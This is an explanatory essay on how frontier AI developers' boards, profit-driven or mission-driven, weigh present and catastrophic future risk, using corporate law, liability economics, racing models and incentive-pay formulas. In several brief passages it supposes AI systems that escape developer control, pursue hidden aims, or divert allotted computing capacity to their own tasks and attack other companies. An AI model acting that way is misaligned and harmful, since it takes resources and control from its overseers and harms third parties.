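# How the boards of frontier AI developers weigh present and future risk under profit and mission ownership

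## What boards do and who controls frontier AI developers

A frontier AI developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. In December 2026, the leading Western ones are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceX, the rocket company that took over Elon Musk's AI firm xAI in February 2026. All of them seek large revenues from AI. OpenAI and Anthropic also adopted unusual legal structures because their founders feared that a company that pursued only profit would make unsafe choices (McDonnell and Rozenshtein, 2024, *The Promise and Perils of Nontraditional Corporate AI Governance*). How a developer weighs profit against safety depends a good deal on its board of directors, the small group with legal authority over the company, and on who chooses the board's members.

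Some frontier AI developers have a profit board, meaning that investors, founders or a parent company choose the directors and expect them to raise the company's value. Others have a mission board, meaning that a foundation, trust or similar body with a public purpose chooses the directors or can hold them to account, and the directors have the power to put that purpose above profit. These labels describe only whom the directors answer to, and either kind of board can be careful or careless.

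### The work of a board

A company's directors hire the chief executive, approve the long-term strategy and the largest commitments, oversee risks, and dismiss the chief executive if they lose confidence. They do not manage the company day to day. The law of the state where a US company incorporates governs relations between its directors and shareholders, and most large companies choose Delaware. The subchapter *Directors and Officers* of the Delaware Code puts a company's business under the direction of its board unless the company's charter (its founding document, the certificate of incorporation) provides otherwise.

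At an AI developer, strategy includes how many billions to spend on data centers and how much of the resulting computing power to give safety researchers. Boards seldom make decisions about a particular model. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that at OpenAI the chief executive, or a designee, judges whether a model is safe enough to release, though a committee of the nonprofit parent's board can halt the release. Anthropic's prospectus does not make clear who makes the final decision. A board therefore influences releases mostly through the executive it appoints, the procedures it approves and the information it demands.

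The Delaware Code protects directors who rely in good faith on reports from the company's officers and employees, or from outside experts the company has selected with reasonable care. The rule is sensible because few directors could test a model themselves, but it also means that a board may learn about a model's dangers largely from people who work for the chief executive.

Shareholders elect the directors, ordinarily with one vote per share, and the holders of a majority of the votes can remove a director with or without cause. If the board has staggered terms, they need cause unless the charter says otherwise. A charter can, however, reserve seats for the holders of a particular class of shares, and then only those holders can remove without cause the directors they elected. Anthropic's trust, OpenAI's nonprofit parent and Musk at SpaceX have very different aims, but each fills most of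 the board's seats through a special class of shares.

### What the law demands of directors

A fiduciary duty is the obligation of someone who manages other people's affairs to put those people's interests first. Delaware directors owe the company and its stockholders two such duties, loyalty and care, which the state explains for lay readers in Delaware Corporate Law's *The Delaware Way*. The duty of loyalty requires directors to act in good faith for the company, and forbids them to profit at its expense or to break the law for the sake of profit. They must also make a good-faith effort to maintain compliance policies and monitor senior managers. The duty of care requires them to inform themselves before deciding and to read critically what management gives them. Courts find a breach of care only where directors were grossly negligent.

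The business judgment rule limits how courts enforce these duties. If most of the directors have no conflicting interest in a decision and make it with due care and in good faith, a court will not second-guess it, even if it later proves unwise.

Suppose a board holds back a finished model for three months while staff test whether it can help criminals break into banks. The lost revenue would be easy to count, but a shareholder who sued would still have to show a conflict of interest, bad faith or gross negligence. Proving that the delay was needless would not be enough. The charter may also free directors from paying damages for breaching their duty of care. Texas, SpaceX's home state, wrote a similar presumption in favor of directors into its statutes in 2025. A board that released the same model early, after reading and discussing the test results, would have the same protection.

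Delaware expects directors to consider which legal and ethical course will produce the best outcome for shareholders. McDonnell and Rozenshtein read the state's law as requiring directors to put shareholders' returns first when safety and profit truly conflict, but they also grant that the business judgment rule gives safety-minded managers significant leeway. These two claims are consistent because much depends on how a board justifies its decision. Directors can easily justify safety spending to shareholders if it keeps customers, averts lawsuits or prevents a ruinous accident, and judges will not check the calculations. Directors get into difficulty if they declare that the spending will leave shareholders permanently poorer and that they are doing it for humanity anyway.

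Because courts defer so much to directors, the main constraint on a board comes from whoever can replace it. The board of an ordinary company could spend heavily on preventing distant dangers, win every lawsuit and still be voted out at the next annual meeting. Pressure can also come from people without votes, because a developer needs staff and capital and can lose both. When OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, investors had no vote over the directors. Yet nearly 670 of about 700 employees threatened to leave, according to *Novel Corporate Governance Structures* (Fan and Nguyen, 2025), and within days Altman was back and a new board was in place.

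Shareholders have their own protection, limited liability. They can lose what they paid for their shares, but the company's creditors and victims cannot normally pursue them for more. Anthropic sold shares to the public in November at $83 each (Anthropic, 2026), so a person who bought one can lose at most $83, however much the company might owe in damages. If a company worth $100 billion caused $300 billion of harm, its owners could lose the $100 billion, and insurers, governments or the victims would bear the rest.

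### Present risk and future risk

Present risk is harm that is already occurring or would appear within a few years, such as fraud, security breaches or injury to users from a chatbot's dangerous medical advice. Future risk is harm, up to catastrophe, that more capable systems may cause later and that has little or no track record. An example is an AI system that escapes its developer's control and acts against people on a large scale.

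McDonnell and Rozenshtein sort the dangers by size rather than timing, from bad health advice to one user, through mass disinformation and job loss, up to threats to humanity's existence. Size and timing often go together, but the practical difference for a board is whether a risk has a track record. Directors can ask how many users complained last quarter and what the settlements cost, but there are no such figures for loss of control. A future risk becomes a present one when the first cases appear.

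Releasing a model involves both present and future risk. If a model writes excellent software and is good at finding security flaws, some customers will misuse it within weeks, and the developer can roughly estimate how many and how badly from experience with earlier models. The same model might also give real help to someone building a biological weapon, or pursue aims of its own when thousands of copies work with little supervision, and earlier releases are a poor guide to those risks. Whoever approves the release accepts both kinds of risk at once, but the precautions differ. A filter that blocks requests for phishing emails addresses only the first kind, and a month of tests for hidden aims addresses only the second.

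Holding the model back also has downsides. Users go without something useful, and a rival may release a comparable model with fewer precautions. McDonnell and Rozenshtein stress the second problem, arguing that one developer's caution does little for the world if its competitors rush ahead.

### Forms of ownership

In an ordinary company, shareholders elect the board, and the charter need not name any purpose beyond making money lawfully. The Delaware Code allows a charter to give the company's purpose as any lawful act or activity. Before such a company lists its shares on an exchange, few shareholders vote. Venture capital firms that fund a start-up usually insist on board seats, and Fan and Nguyen describe how the firms use those seats to hire and fire senior managers, approve budgets and steer decisions such as a sale of the company. Founders can end up with a very small stake. According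 to court records cited by Fan and Nguyen, one venture firm held 60% of the start-up NetScaler and the founder held 3%. None of the five developers is structured as an ordinary company.

A founder-controlled company is an ordinary company whose founder holds shares with extra votes, an arrangement known as multi-class shares. Meta and SpaceX are the examples. The founder's control can extend beyond electing directors to the board's most important power, removing the chief executive. At SpaceX, only a vote of the share class that Musk controls can remove him as chief executive, Fortune (2026) reported before the company listed.

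A parent company owns its subsidiary and can replace the subsidiary's directors at any time, so important decisions go to the parent's executives and board. Google DeepMind is a subsidiary of Alphabet, Google's parent company.

A public benefit corporation (PBC) is a for-profit company whose shareholders elect directors and can receive dividends. The subchapter *Public Benefit Corporations* of the Delaware Code requires a PBC's charter to name at least one specific public benefit. The directors must balance that benefit, the stockholders' financial interests, and the best interests of the people whom the company's conduct materially affects. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) identifies its public benefit as the responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit.

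The PBC form lets a director who wants to spend money on safety do so without arguing that it will increase profits, but it does little to persuade a director who doesn't want to. A decision satisfies the balancing duty if it is informed and disinterested and not so bad that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve", a test that a board favoring profit could also pass easily. In *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, Anthropic concedes that the form permits balancing without making directors directly accountable to anyone but stockholders. McDonnell and Rozenshtein say more bluntly that a company can treat the public benefit as a pretext and that the form will do little to stop it.

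The two remaining arrangements change who chooses the directors. In the first, a nonprofit controls a business that can take investors' money. A nonprofit has no shareholders and may not distribute profits, and its directors typically choose their own successors. OpenAI's business is a PBC controlled by the OpenAI Foundation. A special class of stock lets the foundation's board appoint the company's directors, under terms that OpenAI agreed to with the California Attorney General (2025).

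In a company with a trust-elected board, trustees fill seats that would otherwise go to investors' candidates. According to Stokel-Walker, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) chooses four of the company's seven directors. The trust's stock in Anthropic gives it no share of profits. The OpenAI Foundation, by contrast, owns 26% of OpenAI's business, so it gains when the business becomes more valuable.

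### Who can enforce a public purpose

A PBC and a nonprofit may state the same mission, but different people can sue over it. At a PBC, only stockholders can sue over the balancing duty, and the Delaware Code requires them to together own at least 2% of the shares or, at a listed company, $2 million worth if that is less. At Anthropic's offer price, $2 million bought about 24,100 shares, which many investors could afford. Two percent of the 1.127 billion shares in that offering alone would have cost about $1.9 billion. OpenAI has not listed its shares, so its investors must together own the full 2%.

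Users and the wider public have no such right to sue, because the directors of a PBC owe them no duty on account of the stated benefit. They also may not learn how the company is doing. The board must report on its objectives, its standards for measuring progress and its results at least every two years, but only to stockholders unless the charter or bylaws require publication. Stockholders who can sue may argue that the board gave the mission too much weight.

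State attorneys general can enforce a nonprofit's mission. Not For Private Gain, a campaign that opposed OpenAI's 2025 restructuring plans, emphasized this power in a letter to the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who could at the time hold the whole enterprise to its charitable mission. They kept a role after the restructuring. Delaware's attorney general, for example, must receive advance notice of significant changes in OpenAI's governance, according to Delaware News' *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). An attorney general has the right mandate, but also many other cases and little inside knowledge of AI. Between interventions, a nonprofit's directors face neither votes nor lawsuits from shareholders, which McDonnell and Rozenshtein consider a possibly severe accountability problem.

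### The five developers in December 2026

SpaceX went public in June 2026 and Anthropic in November, as CBS News reported in *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*. Neither listing gave outside investors the power to choose most of the board. Musk's special shares elect the majority at SpaceX, according to its *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), and the trust elects it at Anthropic. Altman ruled out an OpenAI listing in 2026, citing its safety work, according to Stan (2026) in *Sam Altman rules out an OpenAI listing in 2026*.

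| Developer | Legal form | Who elects most directors | Listed shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Delaware PBC under a nonprofit | The OpenAI Foundation's board | No |
| Anthropic | Delaware PBC | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Yes, since November 2026 |
| Google DeepMind | Subsidiary of Alphabet | Alphabet, where the founders Larry Page and Sergey Brin hold about half the votes | Parent only |
| Meta | Ordinary corporation with multi-class shares | Its founder, Mark Zuckerberg | Yes |
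| SpaceX's AI division (formerly xAI) | Part of SpaceX, a Texas corporation with multi-class shares | Elon Musk, for SpaceX as a whole | SpaceX, since June 2026 |

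## How profit and mission goals weigh present and future risk

Suppose a developer's board must decide whether to release a new model. The release would probably earn a lot of money, but it has a small chance of causing a catastrophe. A profit board and a mission board can agree on every fact about the model, including the chance of catastrophe, and still decide differently because they count different gains and losses. A short calculation with invented figures shows when their decisions differ.

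### One release, two boards

Let p be the probability that the release leads to a catastrophe. The other quantities are sums of money.

| Symbol | Meaning | Figure |
|---|---|---|
| B | What the owners earn from the release if all goes well | $20 billion |
| E | The value of the company, which is the most its owners can lose | $1 trillion |
| S | What everyone else gains from the release if all goes well | $80 billion |
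| H | The total cost of a catastrophe to society, owners included | $100 trillion |

The last figure is roughly what the world economy produces in a year. A real board would struggle to estimate p and H, but the arithmetic shows what would follow from such estimates.

If a profit board releases the model, the owners gain B with probability 1 − p and lose E with probability p. On average they come out ahead if (1 − p)B is greater than pE, which is the same as

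p < B / (B + E).

With these figures the limit is 20/1,020, or about 2%. A mission board also counts the public's gains, and it counts the whole of H instead of stopping at E. Its limit is

p < (B + S) / (B + S + H),

which comes to 100/100,100, or about 0.1%. If p is 1%, the release is worth $9.8 billion to the owners on average and costs society $901 billion. The profit board releases the model and the mission board holds it back.

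The boards disagree because the owners collect a fifth of the benefit but bear a hundredth of the harm. The other $99 trillion is external harm, which falls on other people and which the owners do not pay for. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for licensing AI models, describes the same imbalance, in which large-scale risks are spread across whole populations while developers and users take most of the rewards.

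The mission board can also be more willing to release than the profit board. Suppose the model would speed up medical research so much that S is $5 trillion. The profit board's limit stays at 2%, since the owners earn no more than before, but the mission board's limit rises to 5,020/105,020, or about 4.8%. At a p of 3%, only the mission board would release the model. With the other figures unchanged, the mission board is more willing whenever S exceeds about $2 trillion.

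Some evidence suggests that S is large compared with B. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) compares how often competing developers release models with how often a planner who counted everyone's benefit would release them. The benefits developers fail to capture create a larger gap between the two rates than the customers they take from one another do. Where the danger is small, this supports releasing models faster than profit alone would justify. It also means that a mission board that overestimates its product's benefits can persuade itself to accept large risks. However, a board that gave weight to future generations might set H ten times higher, and then even a $5 trillion benefit would justify a risk of only about 0.5%.

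These limits apply to a single release, and according to the same paper, the leading developers release about six frontier models a year. A profit board that accepted a risk of just under 2% on each release would face a risk of about 11% over the year.

### Harms that the owners pay for

Profit and mission boards have much less to disagree about on most present risks. Suppose a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice that has a 40% chance of causing $2 billion of harm, and a $300 million filter would cut the chance to 10%. If courts would make the company pay for the harm, the filter would save the owners $600 million on average, so a profit board would buy it even without any concern for humanity. Avoiding lost customers and regulatory investigations would add to the savings. A profit board may even handle such risks better than a mission board whose directors are less interested in refund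 requests and phishing emails than in the survival of humanity.

Trout (2025) generalizes this point in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work*. Market forces reinforce the law for small risks and for accidents that hurt a product's users, because they can take their business elsewhere. Market discipline is weaker for catastrophes that harm bystanders. Trout works for an AI underwriting company and favors compulsory insurance, but this part of the argument draws on older economic research about accidents in general.

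The rule implies that who is harmed matters as much as when the harm occurs. Some present harm is also external. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the example of AI-generated intimate images made without consent, which cause the victims psychological and social harm. Victims who were never customers cannot punish the developer by leaving. Unless they sue or a regulator steps in, a profit board has little financial reason to act.

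*AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (2026) finds a similar split in a formal model of an economy where companies give AI agents computing capacity. An agent may divert some of that capacity to its own task. The company then loses useful work and income, so its investors have a reason to care. But if the agent also damages other companies (the paper's example is an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models), those investors may ignore part of the cost.

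### Harms larger than the company

Limited liability caps the owners' losses. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) examines how such a cap affects safety when people and companies cannot pay in full for the harm they cause. Someone with $30,000 will treat an accident that brings $100,000 of liability the same as one that brings $30,000, since either takes everything. Similarly, an electric utility with $100 million in assets might build a nuclear plant that could cause billions in losses.

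The utility may therefore build a plant that it should not build, and may then spend too little on running it safely. The release calculation above covers only the first mistake. For the second, suppose two more months of testing would cut p from 1% to 0.5%. The owners would lose $1.02 trillion in a catastrophe, so the tests are worth half a percent of that to them, or about $5 billion. A profit board will agree to the tests only if the delay costs less than this benefit. A mission board would accept a cost of up to about $500 billion.

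In Shavell's model, an injurer with very few assets takes no care, and care increases with wealth. Large, successful developers therefore have more reason to be careful. A start-up worth $10 billion that stood to gain the same $20 billion would release the AI model at any p below 67%, while the trillion-dollar company would release it only if p were below 2%. Owners with a trillion dollars at stake have a strong motive to avoid disasters, even if it is weaker than society's.

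Making the owners cover the full $100 trillion would not be ideal either. If they still earned only $20 billion from success, the profit board's limit would fall to 0.02%, a fifth of the mission board's. Because most of the benefit goes to other people, the profit board would then turn down releases that are good for the world.

The problem is milder under a negligence rule, which requires only reasonable care. A company that takes reasonable care owes nothing, so even one with modest assets may find the precautions worth paying for. But courts must be able to determine what reasonable care is. They can do this for bad medical advice, but nobody has settled what precautions are reasonable against a model that might pursue its own goals.

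Insurance does not solve the problem unless somebody makes companies buy it. In Shavell's example, 70% of the premium for $100,000 of cover would pay for losses that the person with $30,000 would not bear without insurance. If p is 1%, the fair premium for $10 trillion of cover would be $100 billion, five times what the developer hopes to earn from the release, and probably no insurer could pay such a claim.

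Governments can require companies to carry liability insurance or hold a minimum level of assets, but Shavell's *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (2005) warns that such rules may shut out some companies that ought to operate. Compulsory insurance also weakens a company's motive to take care if the insurer cannot observe how careful it is. An insurer can check whether a developer has installed a filter more easily than whether its staff take a worrying test result seriously.

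Lawmakers have even fewer options for the worst cases. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a model of the race to build human-level AI, notes that a penalty triggered by human extinction is useless because nobody would be left to collect it. The paper proposes that a developer put up money before deployment and forfeit it for a failure that comes before any catastrophe, such as deploying without an independent safety certificate. Trout's *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024) draws on nuclear power and accepts an explicit cap on damages in exchange for liability without proof of fault. A cap weakens deterrence less than it seems to, because a company already can't pay more than it has.

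Limited liability can make owners careless about risk, and it can even make them prefer it. Jensen and Meckling (1976) describe how owners who have borrowed heavily gain by switching to riskier projects, which economists call risk-shifting. Suppose a company owes its lenders $90 billion. A cautious plan would leave it worth $100 billion for certain, so the owners would keep $10 billion. A gamble would leave it worth either $150 billion or $30 billion, with equal chances. The gamble is worth less on average, at $90 billion, but the owners would get $60 billion half the time and nothing otherwise, an average of $30 billion. Their extra $20 billion comes at the lenders' expense.

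Lenders know that a company's owners may switch to riskier projects after borrowing. As Jensen and Meckling note, nobody will lend $100 million to a business in which the owner has put $10,000, and lenders who expect a switch pay less for the company's bonds. The future victims of an AI accident also bear the company's risk, but they cannot charge for it, demand a say in the company's plans or refuse to take part. Owners are most tempted to gamble when a developer is already in trouble, because they have little left to lose and a risky release might save them.

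### Harms that come later

Profit-seeking owners neglect some future harms because they discount the future. An investor who requires a return of 15% a year can cover a fixed $100 billion liability due in ten years by setting aside about $25 billion today, so a board that uses this rate will spend no more than $25 billion today to avoid the liability.

Discounting does little to reduce the owners' loss if a future disaster destroys the company itself. If the company pays no dividends and its shares are fairly priced to return 15% a year, a company worth $1 trillion today should be worth about $4 trillion in ten years. Discounted at 15%, the loss of that $4 trillion still costs the owners about $1 trillion now, because the value of their shares today consists entirely of what the company will be worth later. Dividends would reduce the loss a little. If the company paid out 2% of its value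 every year, the owners would have received nearly a fifth of today's value before the disaster.

Discounting can matter more to a mission board. If the $100 trillion catastrophe is ten years away and the benefits come now, a mission board that discounts at 2% a year has a risk limit of about 0.12%. If its finance staff use the investors' rate of 15% only because it is standard, the limit rises to 0.4%.

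Impatience still affects a profit board by lowering E, because investors who demand higher returns will pay less for the same future profits. If E fell to $500 billion while the release still earned $20 billion, the board's limit would rise from 2% to 3.8%. An expected government rescue would also raise the limit, because the owners would no longer lose everything. These limits reflect what owners would want if they thought it through, and directors who look only a year or two ahead are a separate problem.

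### What rivals would do anyway

The analysis so far has treated the board as if it decided alone, but frontier developers often release models soon after their rivals do. In the data behind *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, the leading developer's median frontier release came one week after a rival's. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that a company that delays a release for more testing may lose market share to less cautious competitors.

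Suppose a competitor would cause the same catastrophe with probability 0.8 if this developer held back. Either board's decision then affects only a fifth of the danger, so both boards' limits on p rise roughly fivefold, to about 9% for the profit board and 0.5% for the mission board.

Every developer can reason this way. If two profit boards each put p at 5%, releasing would lose each set of owners $31 billion on average, so neither board would do it alone. But if each thinks the other will probably release, each has a limit of 9%, and both go ahead. The forecasts come true because both boards acted on them, and both sets of owners are worse off than if neither had released. An anonymous participant in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, expected companies to release models "even when internally they understand that outsized harms are probable".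 That is one person's prediction, but well-informed boards could reach this outcome by the reasoning above.

A mission board has a further reason to distrust the argument, because a rival that would cause the same harm would presumably also deliver most of the same benefits. If four-fifths of the benefits would arrive anyway, both sides of the mission board's calculation shrink by the same proportion and its limit returns to 0.1%. Revenue that moves from one developer to another adds nothing for society. The profit board can't make this correction, because its owners earn the $20 billion only if their own company releases its model. To justify joining a race, a mission board needs the stronger claim that its own model would be safer than the rival's and would replace it.

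Rivals that care only about profit can show more restraint if they can respond to each other. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, a company suffers the same ruin whether it or its rival deploys the fatal system, so the severity of the ruin does not affect its decision to deploy. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, the economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026) reach a more hopeful result by modeling two companies that can watch each other and change speed at any time.

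In the model, a safety threshold represents progress in safety research and public preparedness, and it rises at a fixed rate. There is no danger while the most advanced system is at or below the threshold. Above it, a disaster that permanently ends both companies' profits can happen at any time, and its likelihood stays the same or rises as the system moves further above the threshold. The companies can race at full speed or advance only as fast as the threshold rises.

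Racing makes profits grow faster until a disaster happens. If both companies start level with the threshold, pacing together is worth more to them than racing together when the yearly risk of disaster from racing is greater than the growth they would give up. For example, if profits grow by 20% a year at full speed and safety advances half as fast, pacing reduces growth by 10 percentage points. Pacing is then worth more if racing carries a disaster risk of more than about 10% a year.

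The companies may not show restraint even though both would gain from it. Fudenberg and Koh find that racing is the only stable outcome when the risk is low. At intermediate levels of risk, both racing and pacing are stable, so the outcome depends largely on what each company expects the other to do. When the risk is high enough, only pacing is stable, even if neither company gives any weight to harm that doesn't affect its own finances. Faster safety progress and more patient owners both make pacing easier, and it would be easier still if the companies cared about the public.

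Secrecy makes restraint harder, because a developer gains more from cheating if it can build a lead internally before its rival notices. The result also depends on the assumption that a disaster ruins both companies. The prospect of a catastrophe that killed many people but left the rival in business, perhaps with new customers, would restrain them less.

Contrary to the usual account, competition can make a profit board accept less risk, because it can reduce what a release earns. If rivals drove the earnings from this release down from $20 billion to $5 billion, the board's limit would fall from 2% to 0.5%, since the owners would be risking the same trillion dollars for less.

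### Shareholders with wider interests

Hart and Zingales (2017) argue in *Companies Should Maximize Shareholder Welfare Not Market Value* that real shareholders care about more than money. Many pay extra for electric cars or free-range chicken, and they may want the companies they own to show the same concern. The discussion of profit boards so far has assumed that shareholders want only the highest value for one company.

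The economist Milton Friedman argued that companies should make money and let their owners spend it on good causes. Hart and Zingales agree when owners can do the same good themselves, as with gifts to charity, but disagree when the same act produces both profit and damage and no one can cheaply undo the damage. A catastrophic AI release is a very clear case of such damage, since shareholders could not use their dividends to reverse it.

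In their model, a shareholder votes for the clean option if the weight she gives to harm done to others is greater than the profit she forgoes divided by the damage she prevents. If she must choose between $150 of profit with $60 of pollution and $100 of profit with none, she votes for the second only if she counts a dollar of harm to others as more than 83 cents of her own. The threshold is far lower for the release at a p of 1%. Holding back costs the owners $9.8 billion on average and spares everyone else a net loss of about $911 billion, so a shareholder should vote to hold back if she counts a dollar of harm to others as more than about 1.1 cents of her own.

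A little altruism could therefore have a large effect, provided that shareholders get to vote and believe the estimates. Hart and Zingales assume that people feel responsible only for outcomes they help decide. On that assumption, a shareholder who would vote against pollution will still pay full price for shares in a polluter, and will sell to a buyer who plans to pollute, because her own sale is unlikely to change the outcome. In *The New Corporate Governance*, Hart and Zingales (2022) report a dramatic rise in shareholder pressure on environmental and social issues, some of it for actions that may lower a company's market value. This is evidence that shareholders have altruistic motives, but it does not yet show how strong those motives are when the harm is a disputed forecast about AI.

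Shareholders might also want caution out of self-interest. Large funds own shares in thousands of companies, and a catastrophe at one would damage the rest. Suppose a catastrophe would reduce the value of the other companies in a fund's portfolio by $30 trillion, while a successful release would increase it by $20 billion. If the fund owns the same fraction of every company, it should want a risk limit of 40/31,040, or about 0.13%, which is close to the mission board's 0.1%.

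The overlap is incomplete because the fund has no financial reason to count the losses of people who own no shares, except where these reduce other companies' profits. Hart and Zingales also report a concern that companies with the same diversified shareholders may compete less and charge customers more. Weaker competition might slow a dangerous race, but customers would pay higher prices.

These shareholders need influence over the board for either motive to matter. They have little at Anthropic, SpaceX and Meta, where a trust or a founder chooses most of the directors. These arrangements can protect a cautious board from a buyer who cares only about money, but they also prevent millions of savers with diversified pensions and ordinary moral concerns from outvoting a reckless board.

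## How well profit and mission can be measured

Anyone who wants to reward or replace a board needs a way to judge its performance. Investors can compare a company's profits and share price with those of its rivals. A foundation or trust that wants to know whether its directors have made AI safer has no similar measure. The lack of one affects how a board can pay its executives and how far anyone can trust a mission board with power over investors.

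### The case for a single goal

Jensen (2001), in *Value Maximization, Stakeholder Theory, and the Corporate Objective Function*, argues that nobody can maximize two things at once. Suppose a board tells its chief executive to maximize both revenue and safety, and a two-month delay would cost $3 billion and cut the chance of a catastrophe from 1% to 0.9%. The instruction doesn't specify how much money to give up for that reduction in risk, so the executive could defend either choice. Jensen sees this as the main fault of stakeholder theory, the view that managers should serve everyone whom the company affects. Without a clear measure of performance, managers are accountable to nobody, and he suspects that some of them like the theory for that reason. He proposes that they maximize the company's total market value instead.

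The argument shows that a board needs a single scale, but that scale need not be profit. The mission board in the release calculation used the total gains to everyone minus the total harm, and on that scale the delay clearly does more good than harm. But nobody can observe the probability of a catastrophe. A director who wanted to release a model could put the risk at 0.05% instead of 1%, and a later audit would be unlikely to prove the director wrong. Overstated revenue, by contrast, would be discovered within months.

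Jensen also says that maximizing each company's market value is best for society only when there are no monopolies or externalities (harms or benefits to third parties). Economists usually reply that governments should correct these problems and leave companies to pursue value, but this works badly when the harm is larger than the company could ever pay for.

### Paying for what can be measured

A board could accept that safety matters and still pay its executives only for profit, because profit is the part it can measure. In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) show why this can backfire. Their main example is a teacher whose pay depends on students' test scores. The teacher will probably spend more time on the basic skills in the test and less on curiosity, speaking and writing. Some teachers will cheat, as one in South Carolina did in 1989 when she gave her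 students the answers to a statewide test to improve her own rating.

The same model applies to a chief executive who divides her effort between profit and safety. The board sees a profit figure that depends on her profit effort and on luck, but it does not see her safety effort. It pays her a fixed salary plus a bonus of α for each unit of measured profit. The symbols below are separate from those in the release calculation.

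| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| B1 | The value to the board of one more unit of profit effort |
| B2 | The value to the board of one more unit of safety effort |
| C11 | How quickly profit effort becomes more burdensome as the executive does more of it |
| C22 | The same for safety effort |
| C12 | How much one more unit of either kind of effort adds to the burden of the next unit of the other |
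| r | How strongly the executive dislikes risk to her pay |
| σ² | The variance of the luck in measured profit |

Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that people enjoy some work and will do it without a bonus. The executive therefore puts in safety effort up to the point where more of it would become unpleasant, and profit effort up to the point where the burden of one more unit equals α. A higher bonus draws out more profit effort. If the two kinds of effort compete for her time, C12 is positive, and each extra unit of profit effort pushes out C12/C22 units of safety effort. To the board, then, the extra unit is worth only B1 − B2·C12/C22. The board must set this gain against the burden on the executive and the extra salary she needs for bearing the risk of bad luck. The two sides balance when

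α = (B1 − B2·C12/C22) / (1 + rσ²(C11 − C12²/C22)).

Let B1, B2, C11, C22 and rσ² all equal 1. If safety and profit effort do not compete, C12 is 0 and the best bonus is 0.50. The best bonus falls to 0.29 (0.5/1.75) when C12 is 0.5, and to 0.15 when C12 is 0.8. The board cuts the bonus because it has no other way to encourage safety effort. When C12 is 0.5, raising the bonus, α, by 0.10 adds about 0.13 units of profit effort and removes about 0.07 units of safety effort.

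Even a perfect measure of profit (σ² = 0) does not solve the problem, because the best bonus still falls from 1 to 0.5 as C12 rises from 0 to 0.5. If safety effort is worth twice as much to the board as profit effort (B2 = 2), the best bonus is zero when C12 is 0.5. If safety is worth still more, the formula gives a negative bonus, which would mean cutting the executive's pay when profits rise.

The formula also covers the opposite case, where effort on one goal makes the other easier, as sometimes happens when safety research produces a more reliable product. At a C12 of −0.5, the best bonus rises to 0.86. People who expect safety and profit to go together can therefore defend large profit bonuses without valuing safety any less. They disagree with critics of such bonuses about the sign of C12, which probably differs from one safety task to another. For example, stopping a model from inventing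 facts pleases customers, but a long search for hidden aims in a finished model mostly delays its release.

In a stricter version of the model, an hour on one task always takes an hour from the other, and the job is worthless without some of the unmeasured work. The best contract then has no bonus, even for a worker who does not mind risk. Holmstrom and Milgrom use this result to explain why homeowners rarely pay builders extra for finishing on time, although delays are common and unpleasant. A builder in a hurry might neglect quality, which is hard for a homeowner to judge.

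### Executives' share pay

Shares reward an executive for increasing the company's value, so they work partly like the profit bonus in the model. One advantage over a bonus on this year's earnings is that a share price can fall today over harm the company will pay for later. Holmstrom and Milgrom describe a similar contrast in fast food. A franchisee, who runs a restaurant under the chain's name, pays the chain at most 10% of sales, while the manager of a chain-owned restaurant typically gets no explicit bonus. The franchisee can safely have a strong incentive to sell because she also owns the restaurant's future value and would lose money by running it down.

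An executive who must keep her shares for ten years is closer to the franchisee than one who can sell next spring, because she has a reason to care about later harms that would hurt the company. She still has no financial reason to care about harm to outsiders that doesn't affect the share price. For those risks, her shares reward profit while safety goes unmeasured, so the best share award is smaller than it would be if only the owners' financial return mattered.

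A board might prefer to measure safety, however roughly, and tie pay to it. The Harvard Law Review's *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (2025) considers performance share units, which typically deliver a variable number of shares after three years. Executives and employees would get more shares if the company met its safety goals and avoided accidents.

Holmstrom and Milgrom's general formula gives a rough idea of how accurate the safety measure would have to be. With the earlier figures and C12 at 0.5, a board that can measure safety effort exactly as well as profit effort should pay a bonus of 0.40 for each. If the error in the safety measure has nine times the variance of the error in the profit measure, the best bonuses are 0.31 for profit and 0.08 for safety, hardly different from the best bonuses when safety isn't measured at all. A good measure of safety would let a board pay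 more for both goals, so even investors who care only about returns might want one.

Executives can also manipulate a safety score instead of earning it, which is a worse problem than random error. *Amoral Drift* points out that whoever calculates the score has great influence over pay. If the board's own commitment to safety might weaken, an outside body like Anthropic's trust would be a better judge. The article also expresses doubt that pay can be timed to match the risks. Bias in a model's answers shows up quickly, but a danger decades away will do little to restrain a researcher whose shares arrive in three years, and few recruits would accept shares they had to wait decades to receive.

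Two of Holmstrom and Milgrom's other remedies do not require a safety score. A company can put measurable tasks and other tasks in separate jobs, and give strong incentives only for the measurable ones. An AI developer could pay its sales staff by commission and its safety reviewers by salary. The decision to release a model cannot be divided this way, because a delay changes both revenue and risk, and somebody has to weigh the two. The company can also limit what its executives may do. Requiring an independent review before any model is released reduces what an executive can gain by neglecting safety, provided somebody can tell a thorough review from a hasty one.

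### Guardians with an open-ended goal

A mission guardian holds office without investors' votes and can override investors for the sake of a mission. Holmstrom and Milgrom's reasoning suggests paying guardians fixed fees and giving them no shares, so that their pay gives them no reason to favor measurable work over the unmeasured task. But their model assumes that a worker on a fixed wage has a principal, the person she works for, and is willing to divide her time however the principal prefers. Fried and Reiter (2026), in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, call mission guardians "agents without principals". Humanity is supposed to benefit from the guardians' work but cannot instruct them, and their goal is too open-ended for a company to write a contract that rewards them for reaching it.

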